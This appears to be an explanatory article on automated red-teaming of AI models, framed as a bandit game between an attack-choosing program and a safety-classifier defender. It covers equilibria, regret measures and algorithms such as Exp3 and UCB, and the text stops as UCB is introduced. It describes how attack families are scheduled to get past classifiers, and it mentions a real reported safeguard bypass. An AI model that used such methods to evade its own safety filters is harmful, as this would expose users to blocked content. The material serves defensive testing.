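# Adversarial bandit self-play for automated red-teaming: randomised exploration and deterministic optimism compared

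## The red-teaming game: attacks, classifier settings and noisy harm scores

Adversarial bandit self-play organises automated safety tests of AI models as a repeated game between two learning programs. The attacker picks a way of probing the model, and the defender picks a setting for the model's safety filter. Neither has a table of which attacks get past which settings, so each learns only from the scores of the attacks tried. The algorithms come from the study of bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts learns about a machine only by playing it. Some algorithms choose their trials partly at random, while others compute an optimistic estimate for whatever they have tested little and plan as if that estimate were true. The question is which approach finds a model's failures sooner. Most of the relevant theory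 concerns abstract games, and there is much less evidence from tests of real models.

Red-teaming is older than these methods. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* calls the company's earliest efforts "manual", because people did the probing, as when outside experts tested its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. In automated red-teaming, a program does the probing. One reason to automate is cost. Another, according to Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) in *GPT-Red*, is that collections of attacks written by people are limited in size, so a model trained on them learns to resist those particular patterns but remains vulnerable to an adversary who adapts.

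A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks what it flags as harmful. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models and may send a flagged request to a less capable model. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, and a developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably benign requests that the company blocks on purpose, and says that Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier model. To block fewer biology requests, the company later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In its tests, biology requests fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often, according to Anthropic's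 *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

### One round of the game

The game needs two finite lists. The attacker's list contains attack families, each a distinct way of probing a model, and the defender's contains classifier settings. For example, *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) runs a frozen library of 30 attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with no added defence and with three different defences. Its premise is that an attack that succeeds under one defence may fail under another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four classifier systems by how often human testers found serious vulnerabilities and how often the systems refused ordinary traffic. These systems differ in architecture as well as strictness.

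A round then goes as follows.

1. The attacker chooses an attack family *i* and the defender chooses a classifier setting *j*. They choose at the same time, so neither can react to the other's move in that round.
2. The attack runs against the model under the chosen setting.
3. A judge, either a person or another AI model, gives the outcome a harm score. The score equals *A*(*i*, *j*), the average harm for that pair, plus random noise.
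4. Each player updates its estimates or probabilities and the next round begins.

The attacker aims for a high harm score and the defender for a low one. The game is zero-sum because one side's gain is the other's loss. In self-play, both sides learn at the same time, each with its own algorithm.

The numbers *A*(*i*, *j*) form the payoff matrix, with a row for each attack family and a column for each setting. Their meaning depends on the judge. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* records only success or failure, so an entry would be a success rate. A finer judge could grade severity. Anthropic has proposed scoring a bypass on four criteria: how much capability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The mathematics is the same whether an entry of 2/3 means that an attack succeeds two times in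 three or that it always succeeds and does moderate harm.

The matrix takes many trials to learn because the harm scores are noisy. Thirty attacks against four defence conditions give 120 entries. If the judge records only success or failure, 100 trials estimate one success rate with a standard error of at most five percentage points, so estimating every entry this precisely takes 12,000 judged attacks. Bandit algorithms try to avoid most of these trials by rarely sampling the entries that do not matter.

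They have to do it under bandit feedback, where a player sees only the score of the pair actually played, not the rest of the matrix. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) made explicit a distinction that earlier papers seldom drew, between informed and uninformed feedback. Informed players also see which action the opponent took, so they can match each score to the right matrix entry, while uninformed players see only the score. A company testing its own model knows which classifier setting was running, so its attacker can be informed. An outside tester usually cannot know the setting. When a classifier fires, Anthropic's users see a notice that something blocked their request, which gives them more than a score but does not reveal the classifier's configuration.

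If the defender's list has a single entry, the game is an ordinary bandit problem. *RedTWIZ* (2025), an entry in a red-teaming competition, used this one-sided form, treating each attack strategy as an arm and each success as the reward. In the two-player game, an opponent can keep a player from ever collecting the payoffs in part of the matrix by refusing to play certain actions, as Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023) point out in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*. A very harmful entry is no use to an attacker if the defender never uses the setting that allows it. There is therefore no "best entry" to look for, and the theory needs a different objective.

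### Equilibrium in a two-by-two example

A simple example has two attack families and two classifier settings. One family causes severe harm when it gets through, and the other causes mild harm. Each setting stops one family completely.

| | Setting M (stops the mild family) | Setting S (stops the severe family) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe family | 2/3 | 0 |
| Mild family | 0 | 1/3 |

Maiti and colleagues use this matrix, with rows (2/3, 0) and (0, 1/3), as an abstract test case. The attacks and settings are added here as an illustration, and the numbers do not come from any real model.

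The game has no pure equilibrium, which would be a pair of fixed actions where neither side gains by changing its own. If the attacker always used the severe family, the defender would switch to setting S. The attacker would then do better with the mild family, the defender would respond with setting M, and the attacker would switch back to the severe family.

Both sides can do better with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions from which a player draws each move. Suppose the attacker uses the severe family with probability *p*. Against setting M the average score is (2/3)*p*, since only the severe family gets through. Against setting S it is (1/3)(1 − *p*). A defender who knew *p* would pick whichever setting gave the lower figure, so the attacker's best guarantee lies where the two are equal:

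(2/3)*p* = (1/3)(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 1/3.

At that point both settings yield 2/9. The defender's calculation is similar. If the defender uses setting M with probability *q*, the severe family scores (2/3)*q* on average and the mild family scores (1/3)(1 − *q*). These averages are equal at *q* = 1/3, where both are 2/9. Both players' mixed strategies are therefore (1/3, 2/3), and they form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The average score at this equilibrium, 2/9, is called the value of the game.

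The attacker uses the more harmful family only one time in three because using it more often would let the defender reduce the average harm by always blocking it. A severe attack does more harm when it lands, so the defender already blocks it two thirds of the time. If the attacker raised *p* to 1/2, the defender could hold the average harm to 1/6 by staying on setting S, and with *p* at 2/3 the defender could hold it to 1/9. In any game of this diagonal shape, with harms *a* and *b* for the two families, the attacker's equilibrium probability for the first is *b*/(*a* + *b*), so each family's share is inversely proportional to the harm it does. The value of the game is *ab*/(*a* + *b*).

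Both players can guarantee themselves a better result by mixing their choices at random. An attacker who always uses one family cannot guarantee any harm, because some setting stops that family. A defender who always uses one setting can hold the average harm to 1/3 at best, by choosing setting S. Von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that when mixed strategies are allowed, the two players' best guarantees are equal in every finite zero-sum game. When the payoff matrix is known, linear programming finds the equilibrium directly. *Game of Phones* (2026) uses play between language models to estimate the matrix for simulated exchanges between a phone scammer and a program built to waste the scammer's time, then solves for the equilibrium and the value. A bandit algorithm has to approach the equilibrium without knowing the full matrix.

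In the example, the severe and mild families both score 2/9 on average against a defender at equilibrium. They look alike to an uninformed attacker, who sees only the scores, although the severe family does twice as much harm when it gets through. An informed attacker can tell them apart after a modest number of rounds.

### Three kinds of regret

Theorists judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the accumulated shortfall against some benchmark. For games there are three benchmarks, and they encourage different behaviour. Write *i*ₜ and *j*ₜ for the actions in round *t*, *T* for the number of rounds, *V* for the value of the game, and *v* for the most that an attacker using one fixed family could guarantee. From the attacker's side, and averaged over the noise and the random moves:

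- external regret = max over *i* of Σ *A*(*i*, *j*ₜ) − Σ *A*(*i*ₜ, *j*ₜ), the shortfall against the best single family in hindsight;
- Nash regret = *TV* − Σ *A*(*i*ₜ, *j*ₜ), the shortfall against the value of the game;
- pure-strategy maximin regret = *Tv* − Σ *A*(*i*ₜ, *j*ₜ), the shortfall against the best guarantee of a fixed choice.

The defender's versions are the same with the signs reversed.

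Pure-strategy maximin regret is never larger than Nash regret, and Nash regret is never larger than external regret. The first inequality holds because always playing one family is a special case of a mixed strategy, so *v* cannot exceed *V*. The second holds because the equilibrium mix earns at least *V* per round against any opponent. Its total is a weighted average of what the single families would have earned, so the best single family would have earned at least as much.

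Suppose the game above runs for 900 rounds and a careless defender uses each setting 450 times. An attacker playing its equilibrium mix earns an expected total harm score of 200, because the mix earns 2/9 per round against either setting. Playing only the severe family would have earned 300. The attacker's external regret is therefore 100, its Nash regret is zero, and its pure-strategy maximin regret is −200.

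Scoring a red-teamer by external regret would reward it for noticing and exploiting this defender's tendency to leave setting M on too often. That is useful if the deployed system has the same tendency, but external regret is a flawed measure of skill. Maiti and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to show that an opponent can inflict external regret of order √*T* on a player while steadily losing to that player. They compare this to a firm that lets its market share fall from a half to a quarter only to make its rival look bad in hindsight. They also prove that in two-by-two games with a unique equilibrium that mixes both actions, such as the one above, an opponent can force regret of that order even on a player who knows the matrix exactly. This regret comes from the opponent's unpredictability, so learning more about the attacks does not remove it.

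Nash regret measures how far the red-teamer falls short of the harm that even a competent defender could not have prevented. It suits a test against an opponent who will adapt, but it does not penalise the red-teamer for the 100 points it failed to gain in the example above. Ito and colleagues introduced pure-strategy maximin regret because they could prove that it grows much more slowly against arbitrary opponents. How demanding this measure is depends on the matrix. In the running example *v* is zero, so a red-teamer who elicited nothing harmful in 900 rounds would have zero regret. If setting S stopped the severe family only partly, so that its entry rose from 0 to 1/2, the severe family against setting S would be a pure equilibrium with value 1/2. Then *v* would equal *V*, and the measure would be as demanding as Nash regret.

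Results about regret usually state how fast it grows with *T*. If it grows more slowly than *T*, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This is true of both √*T* and log *T* growth, but at 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, √*T* is 100 and log *T* is about 9. All three regrets add up harm scores, but they don't measure how soon the first failure appears or how many different failures turn up.

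### Where chance enters

"Randomised" and "deterministic" are slippery words for these algorithms, because chance can enter at three separate places.

A player may draw its move from a mixed strategy even when it knows every payoff. In the example, a fully informed attacker would still draw the severe family one time in three, because a predictable attacker gets nothing against an alert defender.

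A player can also explore by choosing actions at random according to weights. Exp3 and Tsallis-INF, two algorithms for adversarial bandit problems, give each action a probability, shift probability towards actions that have scored well, and draw the next move from that distribution. The random draw again makes the player hard to predict, but the probabilities come from past scores, not from solving an estimated game. The player keeps learning about apparently poor actions because it still tries them occasionally.

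Finally, a player may add noise to its payoff estimates. Thompson sampling draws a random payoff matrix, with more variation where there is less data, and plans as if that matrix were the true one. Randomised optimism adds noise to estimates already set higher than the data suggest. Adding noise to estimates and using sampling weights both count as randomised exploration, because chance determines which uncertain actions the player tries.

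*Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) describes the algorithm UCB for matrix games as a form of deterministic optimism. The algorithm replaces each unknown entry with an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true average is very unlikely to exceed. It is deterministic in that the same history always produces the same bounds. But it then solves the matrix of bounds for a mixed strategy and draws its move at random from that strategy, so two runs with identical histories can go on to play different attack families. Ito and colleagues study a close relative, Maximin-UCB, which plays the single action with the best guarantee under the bounds instead of drawing one at random.

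| Algorithm | Random noise in the estimates | How it picks the move |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3, Tsallis-INF | No | Draw from sampling weights |
| UCB for matrix games | No | Draw from a computed mixed strategy |
| Thompson sampling for matrix games | Yes | Draw from a computed mixed strategy |
| Maximin-UCB | No | One computed action, no draw |

Comparing UCB for matrix games with Thompson sampling therefore tests only the effect of noise in the estimates, since both draw their moves at random. UCB and Exp3 also differ in the information they use. UCB needs informed feedback and estimates the whole matrix, whereas Exp3 uses only its own scores, so a difference in their results may not come from how they use randomness.

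### What the model assumes

O'Donoghue and colleagues name intrusion detection as one application of their theory. An attacker tries to enter a system, a defender tries to prevent it, and neither knows at first how likely detection is for each pair of actions. Red-teaming a model behind a classifier is similar, but the fit depends on several assumptions, some safer than others.

The lists of attacks and classifier settings are finite. An attacker that only chooses among 30 families cannot find a failure that requires a 31st, whichever algorithm it uses. Wallace and colleagues trained their attacker to write new attacks, which no fixed set of rows can represent. The defender's safety margin is closer to a continuous range than to a list, so a handful of settings only samples it.

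The game assumes that the matrix stays fixed, which is no longer true once a defender retrains a classifier. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The matching entry in the matrix would have dropped almost to zero, and every score gathered before the change would have become misleading. One remedy is to treat a retrained classifier as a new column with no data yet, but the model fits less well when defenders retrain continually.

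The noise has zero mean, so the judge's chance errors cancel out over many trials. But if the judge consistently overrates one attack family, that family's row is permanently shifted, and no algorithm that uses only the scores can detect the shift.

The two sides choose at the same moment. In *MAGIC* (2026), by contrast, the attacker writes a prompt and the defender responds after seeing it. In the running example, a defender who could see the attack family before choosing a setting would always pick the one that stops it, and the value would fall from 2/9 to zero. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) also lets the defender answer each prompt, and proves that every answer is safe at equilibrium. No such result holds when the defender must choose a setting before seeing the attack and every setting lets some attacks through.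 Simultaneous choice better describes a classifier whose configuration is already in place when the request arrives.

The assumption that attacker and defender have strictly opposed aims fits worst. If the score counts only harm, a setting that blocks every request adds a column of zeros to the matrix, and the defender's best strategy is always to use it. No developer wants to block every request, and Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier because it was blocking harmless questions. *MAGIC* gives attacker and defender separate rewards. Wallace and colleagues call their rewards "typically asymmetric" because they depend on both whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender finished its original task. Keeping the zero-sum mathematics requires either penalising wrongful refusals in the score or limiting the defender to settings whose refusal rate would be acceptable in production.

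## Exp3: choosing attacks at random with learned weights

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire introduced Exp3 ("exponential weights for exploration and exploitation"), the standard algorithm for bandit problems in which an opponent may control the payoffs. An attacker running Exp3 uses only the harm scores of its own attacks, even when it can see the defender's classifier setting. It keeps a numerical weight for each attack family and chooses each attack by drawing a family with probability proportional to its weight.

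### One update by hand

Suppose there are *K* attack families and harm scores lie between 0 and 1. All weights start at 1, and each round has four steps.

1. Draw a family *i* with probability *p*(*i*), its share of the total weight.
2. Run the attack and observe the harm score *x*.
3. Set the estimated score of the chosen family to *x*/*p*(*i*), and that of every other family to zero.
4. Multiply each family's weight by exp(*η* × its estimated score), where *η* is a small positive number, the learning rate.

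For example, two attack families each have a weight of 1 and a probability of 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. The attacker draws the first family and gets a score of 0.6. The estimate is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the first family's weight grows by a factor of exp(0.12), or about 1.127. The second family's weight stays at 1. The first family's new probability is 1.127/2.127, or about 0.53.

The division in step 3, called importance weighting, makes up for rarely chosen families having fewer chances to score. If the attacker draws the second family next, now at probability 0.47, and again scores 0.6, the estimate is 1.28 instead of 1.2. The first family's probability then falls to 0.498, slightly below where it began. A family with probability *p* and score *x* gets the estimate *x*/*p* a fraction *p* of the time and zero otherwise, which averages to *x*. Exp3 therefore has an unbiased estimate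 for all *K* families in every round, although it tests only one.

The original version added a uniform exploration term. With a small probability *γ* the attacker ignores the weights and picks any family with equal chance, so that

*p*(*i*) = (1 − *γ*) × (weight share of *i*) + *γ*/*K*.

With 30 families and *γ* = 0.1, each family's probability is at least 1 in 300. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) explains that later work showed the *γ* term is unnecessary for good average performance. Its version without the term uses losses instead of gains. An attacker's loss is 1 minus the harm score, and a defender's loss is the harm score.

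With this change, the score of 0.6 in the example above becomes a loss of 0.4 and an estimated loss of 0.8. The first family's weight shrinks by a factor of exp(−0.08), and its probability drops to 0.48 instead of rising to 0.53. Both versions favour the better family in the long run, because on average the logarithm of the ratio between two weights moves by *η* times the difference in their scores. From one round to the next, though, the gain version tends to raise the probability of the family it has just tried, while the loss version tends to lower it, which is a mild form of exploration.

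### Regret against any defender

Choosing at random protects the attacker from a defender who could otherwise predict its moves. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that for every deterministic rule there is a sequence of losses that causes regret of at least *T*/2. In the severe-and-mild game, a defender who predicts every attack blocks it, so the attacker scores nothing. If the attacker used the severe family *n* times in *T* rounds, then against the same blocks, always using the severe family would have earned (2/3)(*T* − *n*), and always using the mild family would have earned (1/3)*n*. The larger of these is at least 2*T*/9 for any *n*, so the attacker's regret averages at least 2/9 per round, which is the full value of the game. This argument does not apply to a classifier whose configuration never changes in response to the tester.

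Exp3's external regret grows no faster than the square root of *TK* ln *K*. The proof for the loss version tracks the total weight *W*.

- *W* starts at *K* and can never fall below the weight of any single family. The logarithm of *W* therefore falls over the whole run by at most ln *K* plus *η* times the estimated total loss of whichever family one cares to name.
- In each round the logarithm falls by at least *η* times the loss just suffered, minus a correction of at most *η*²/(2*p*), where *p* is the probability of the family drawn.
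- Comparing the two and dividing by *η*, the attacker's total loss exceeds the named family's estimated loss by at most ln *K*/*η* plus *η*/2 times the sum of the 1/*p* terms.
- The estimated loss is correct on average. The average of 1/*p* in a round is the sum over families of *p* × 1/*p*, which is exactly *K*.

The regret is therefore at most ln *K*/*η* + *ηKT*/2. This bound is smallest when *η* = √(2 ln *K*/(*KT*)), where it equals √(2*TK* ln *K*).

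No step uses the number of classifier settings or the defender's reasons for choosing them, so the defender may have any number of settings and may react to everything that happened in earlier rounds, as long as it commits to a setting before the current attack is drawn. If the defender does react, the bound compares the attacker with each fixed family on average over many runs, not with the family that chance favoured in a particular run.

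With 30 families and 12,000 judged attacks, the earlier budget for estimating a whole 30-by-4 matrix, the regret bound is about 1,565, or 0.13 per round. A tester who saw what all 30 families would have scored in each round could do better by a factor of about √*K*, here 5.5. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, attributes this factor to seeing one entry instead of the full column. Little of this loss is avoidable, because Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a lower bound of √(*TK*)/20 for any algorithm. Their hard case is a plain bandit problem with unchanging average scores, which corresponds to a defender with a single setting. So an Exp3 attacker's worst-case regret is higher against an adaptive defender than against a fixed one by at most a constant and a logarithmic factor. Tsallis-INF, a later relative of Exp3, removes the logarithmic factor.

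### The cost of rare choices

Importance weighting gives estimates that are correct on average but vary widely when *p*, the probability of choosing the attack, is small. For a fixed score *x*, the variance of the estimate is *x*²(1/*p* − 1). With a score of 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.6 when *p* is 0.5 and about 6 when *p* is 0.01.

The effect on a single run can be drastic. Suppose a family in a two-family game has a probability of 1% and scores 0.6 when it is next tried, with a learning rate of 0.1. In the gain version without uniform exploration, the estimated gain is 60, so the family's weight grows about 400-fold and its probability rises to 80%. In the loss version, the estimated loss is 40 and the probability falls to about 0.02%. After that one result, the attacker may not try a moderately effective attack again for a very long time.

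A bound on average regret does not show these swings. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference* (2024) notes that Exp3's regret can grow in proportion to *T* in a single run, which is a problem for a red-team that has the budget for only one. The older remedy, Exp3.P, combines uniform exploration with a bonus of *β*/*p* added to every family's estimated gain, where *β* is a small constant. This controls the variance, but Exp3.P keeps trying attacks from families that the evidence already suggests are useless.

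Exp3-IX, where IX stands for implicit exploration, drops the uniform draws and changes the estimate instead. Kocák, Neu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations*, introduced the idea, and Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, proved that it works with high probability for ordinary adversarial bandits. The estimated loss of the chosen family becomes

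loss/(*p* + *γ*),

where Neu recommends setting *γ* to half the learning rate. In the example above, *γ* is 0.05 and the estimated loss is 0.4/0.06, about 6.7 instead of 40. The family's probability falls from 1% to about 0.5%, so the attacker will come back to it. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) calls the technique "merely pretending to explore": explicit exploration distorts the sampling probabilities to tame the variance, whereas implicit exploration distorts the estimates.

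The average estimated loss of that family is now 0.01 × 6.7, or 0.067, although its true loss is 0.4. Exp3-IX underestimates losses, most of all for the families it seldom tries, so rarely tried attacks look better than they are. Neu proves that the accumulated estimates are in effect lower confidence bounds on the true losses, which for an attacker means upper confidence bounds on harm. Exp3.P's bonus has the same effect. Randomised exploration and optimism are therefore not fully separate approaches, since the versions of Exp3 with reliable single-run guarantees use both.

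Neu's guarantee for a single run is

2√(2*KT* ln *K*) + (√(2*KT*/ln *K*) + 1) ln(2/*δ*),

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For 30 families, 12,000 attacks and 95% confidence this comes to about 4,830, or 0.40 per round, three times the bound on Exp3's average. Such worst-case figures say little about typical behaviour, and Neu also ran an experiment. It had ten actions and a million rounds. Eight actions had an average loss of 0.5 throughout and a ninth had 0.4. The tenth was the worst at 0.6 until halfway, when its loss dropped to 0.1, much as an attack might start to work after a change to a classifier. Neu tried learning rates from a hundredth to a hundred times the theoretical value, with 50 runs of each. Exp3-IX had much lower regret than Exp3.P, and it coped with the change far more reliably than plain Exp3 across the range of learning rates. In several experiments Exp3-IX still drew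 every action roughly √*T* times without being forced to, which left open whether that much exploration is necessary.

### Why the averages settle and the latest strategies circle

In self-play, the defender also runs Exp3. It draws a classifier setting from its own weights, and its loss is the harm score. Each side's regret bound holds against any opponent, including another learner. Together, the two bounds show how close the pair comes to a Nash equilibrium.

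Write *P*ₜ and *Q*ₜ for the mixed strategies of attacker and defender in round *t*, and *A*(*P*, *Q*) for the average harm score when they play *P* and *Q*. Measured on the strategies themselves, the external regrets are:

- attacker: max over *i* of Σ *A*(*i*, *Q*ₜ) − Σ *A*(*P*ₜ, *Q*ₜ);
- defender: Σ *A*(*P*ₜ, *Q*ₜ) − min over *j* of Σ *A*(*P*ₜ, *j*).

When the two are added, the middle sums cancel. What remains is the best total that one fixed attack family could have earned against all the defender's strategies, minus the lowest total to which one fixed setting could have held all the attacker's strategies. Average scores are linear in each player's strategy, so dividing by *T* turns these totals into scores against the time-averaged strategies *P̄* and *Q̄*:

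(attacker's regret + defender's regret)/*T* = max over *i* of *A*(*i*, *Q̄*) − min over *j* of *A*(*P̄*, *j*).

The right-hand side is the equilibrium gap of the averages, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best reply while the other stays fixed. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Freund and Schapire established the link between regret and equilibrium in the 1990s, and Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, state it as an exact equality for a wider class of games.

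With 30 families and four settings, Exp3's two bounds add up to about 1,930 after 12,000 rounds, which guarantees a gap of at most 0.16. The bound on the gap shrinks as 1/√*T*, so guaranteeing a gap of 0.05 takes about 124,000 judged attacks. These figures apply to strategies averaged over many runs as well as over time. Exp3-IX gives a guarantee for a single run, but it is weaker.

The identity covers only the averages. In the severe-and-mild game, let *p* be the attacker's probability of choosing the severe family and *q* the defender's probability of choosing setting M, which lets that family through. Both are 1/3 at equilibrium. The severe family outscores the mild one by (2/3)*q* − (1/3)(1 − *q*) = *q* − 1/3. Each player's drift therefore depends only on how far the other player is from equilibrium. It is *q* − 1/3 for the attacker and 1/3 − *p* for the defender. If the defender uses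 M too often, the attacker moves towards severe attacks. Once *p* passes 1/3, the defender starts using M less, but the attacker keeps increasing *p* until *q* has fallen below 1/3. The attacker then lowers *p*, but the defender keeps reducing *q* until *p* has fallen below 1/3.

When both sides learn at the same rate from exact average scores in very small steps, this motion is a closed loop. If both sides start at 50:50, the attacker's use of the severe family swings between about 0.14 and 0.57 indefinitely. The averages over a full loop are still correct. Since *p* returns to its starting value, the drifts *q* − 1/3 must cancel, so *q* averages exactly 1/3. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that this idealised motion is typical of a large class of learning rules in zero-sum games. Almost every path returns arbitrarily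 close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the two players use different rules from the class.

Randomness does not stop the cycling. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, studied a broad class of algorithms with the best possible regret in two-by-two competitive games. They proved that the players' current strategies cannot be guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, because the moves actually drawn are random. The result extends to popular "optimistic" variants, where "optimistic" means giving extra weight to the most recent observation, not using upper confidence bounds.

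Someone who stops a run and keeps only the latest attacker therefore gets the mix from whatever point in the cycle the run had reached. In the idealised loop, an attacker saved at *p* = 0.57 can guarantee an average harm of only 0.14 against a defender who adapts to it, and one saved at *p* = 0.14 can guarantee only 0.10. The time-averaged attacker guarantees 0.22, the value of the game. The latest defender is just as unreliable. If a developer deployed the defender saved at *q* = 0.57, an attacker who always used the severe family would cause an average harm of 0.38, well above the 0.22 that the equilibrium mix allows.

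For a finite list of attacks, the remedy is to keep a running average of the probabilities, which takes only 30 numbers for 30 families. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) points out that averaging is harder when the attacker is a neural network. Drawing one of many saved versions of the network at random for each attack has the same effect as averaging, but the versions take up storage and must have been saved during training.

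### Making the latest strategies converge

Other research changes the algorithms so that the current strategies, *P*ₜ and *Q*ₜ, approach equilibrium. This property, called last-iterate convergence, is measured by the equilibrium gap of *P*ₜ and *Q*ₜ themselves. The hard case is "uncoupled" learning, in which both players are uninformed and do not communicate.

*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gave the first convergence rate for this setting. Its algorithm is Exp3-IX with an added entropy term, *ε* ln *p*, in each action's estimated loss. The term is more negative for rarer actions, so it pulls every strategy towards the uniform distribution. This pull turns the loop into an inward spiral, but it also moves the resting point slightly away from the true equilibrium, so *ε* has to shrink over time. The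 algorithm shrinks it as *t* to the power −1/8. The equilibrium gap falls at that same rate with high probability, or as *t* to the power −1/6 on average. Convergence is extremely slow, since halving the gap at the first rate takes 256 times as many rounds.

Cai, Luo and colleagues instead had both players play the running average of their strategies. In each phase, the players hold their averaged strategies fixed, apart from a little uniform exploration, and measure how well every action does against the opponent's average. Subtracting the previous phase's results recovers what each action would have earned against the opponent's latest unaveraged strategy, which the underlying learning algorithm needs to know. The subtraction magnifies measurement errors, so the length of each phase must grow as the fourth power of the phase number. After *n* phases the players have used about *n*⁵ rounds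 and reached a gap of about 1/*n*, so the gap falls as *t* to the power −1/5, where *t* is the number of rounds.

No uncoupled algorithm can match the 1/√*t* rate of the averages. *The Harder Path* proves this lower bound using a two-by-two game with an unknown small number *ε*, which may be positive or negative. In red-teaming terms, setting 1 allows average harms of 2/3 − *ε* and 1/3 + *ε* from two attack families, and setting 2 allows 1/3 and 2/3. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is 50:50 whatever *ε* is, and against it both settings average exactly 1/2. The defender's equilibrium mix depends on *ε*, but the defender cannot learn *ε* from the scores when the attacker plays at equilibrium.

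The defender can learn only while the attacker deviates. If the attacker's probabilities are off by *d*, the harm under setting 1 shifts by 2*dε*, and telling a positive *ε* from a negative one takes on the order of 1/(*dε*)² rounds. With a large, constant *d*, the defender can detect an *ε* of about 1/√*T* in *T* rounds. But last-iterate convergence forces *d* to shrink with the gap. If *d* and *ε* both equal the gap, the required number of rounds is on the order of gap⁻⁴, so the gap cannot fall faster than *T*^(−1/4). This limit applies to high-probability guarantees; for the average gap, the limit is *T*^(−1/3). Exploration that looks wasteful for one side therefore gives the other side information, and an attacker that settles early slows the defender's learning.

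*The Harder Path* also contains two algorithms that reach these limits. One alternates between rounds of Exp3-IX and rounds that play its current average, but the two players must share a random seed so that they explore at the same time. The other adds a strong entropy term to Exp3 and needs the length of the run in advance. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removes both conditions by replacing the entropy term with a log-barrier, a penalty of −ln *p* summed over the actions. The log-barrier penalises very small probabilities much more heavily than entropy does, which limits how far one extreme estimate can move a strategy. The gap falls as *t* to the power −1/4, up to logarithms, in every round and with high probability.

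The bound has large constants. For 30 families and four settings, it is at least 68 divided by the fourth root of *t*, even without its logarithmic factor, so it stays above 1, the largest possible gap, for more than 21 million rounds. The paper conjectures that the constants are reasonable in practice. Until someone shows that, a red team working from a finite list has little reason to prefer this method to storing an average.

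A defender that sees the attacker's actions avoids this obstacle, because it can estimate *ε* directly even while the attacker plays 50:50. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games…*, use this information to make the latest strategies converge at a rate of 1/√*t*. Their algorithm estimates the payoff matrix, solves it with a log-barrier added, and then holds the solution fixed while it gathers data, updating only about log *t* times in *t* rounds. In experiments on a benchmark of security games, it converged faster than methods that ignore the opponent's actions. Hait and colleagues also note that the latest strategies of algorithms based on upper confidence bounds fail to converge even with a single player, because these algorithms occasionally return to a bad action to check it. Switching from Exp3 and its relatives, which cycle, to deterministic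 optimism therefore does not by itself make the latest strategy safe to keep.

| Strategies that converge | Feedback | Equilibrium gap after *t* rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms | Rounds needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time averages under Exp3-IX | Uninformed | *t*^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Latest, Cai and colleagues, 2023 | Uninformed | *t*^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| Latest, Cai and colleagues, 2025 | Uninformed | *t*^(−1/5) | 32 times |
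| Latest, Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | Uninformed | *t*^(−1/4), the best possible | 16 times |
| Latest, Hait and colleagues, 2026 | Informed | *t*^(−1/2) | 4 times |

The informed rate also leaves out a large constant factor. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) gives the existing bound as *d*²/√*t* for *d* actions per player, so with 30 actions the factor is 900.

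Two other results from 2026 reach *t* to the power −1/4, but for different games. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that players observe the average payoff of their mixed strategies, whereas a red-teamer sees the score of one sampled attack. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) extends the rate to games that move between states, where each choice affects both the current score and the next state. An attack spread over several turns of a conversation has that structure, but Zhang's proof requires that play can reach every state from every other in bounded expected time, whatever the players do.

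## UCB for matrix games: assuming the best of attacks not yet tried

O'Donoghue and colleagues' UCB algorithm for matrix games relies on the defender's moves, which Exp3 ignores. The attacker keeps an upper confidence bound for every pair of attack family and classifier setting. It adds the most to its estimates for pairs that have rarely come up, so it tends to choose families it has hardly tried.

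### One round of the algorithm

Suppose there are *K* attack families, *L* classifier settings and *T* rounds. Each round has four steps.

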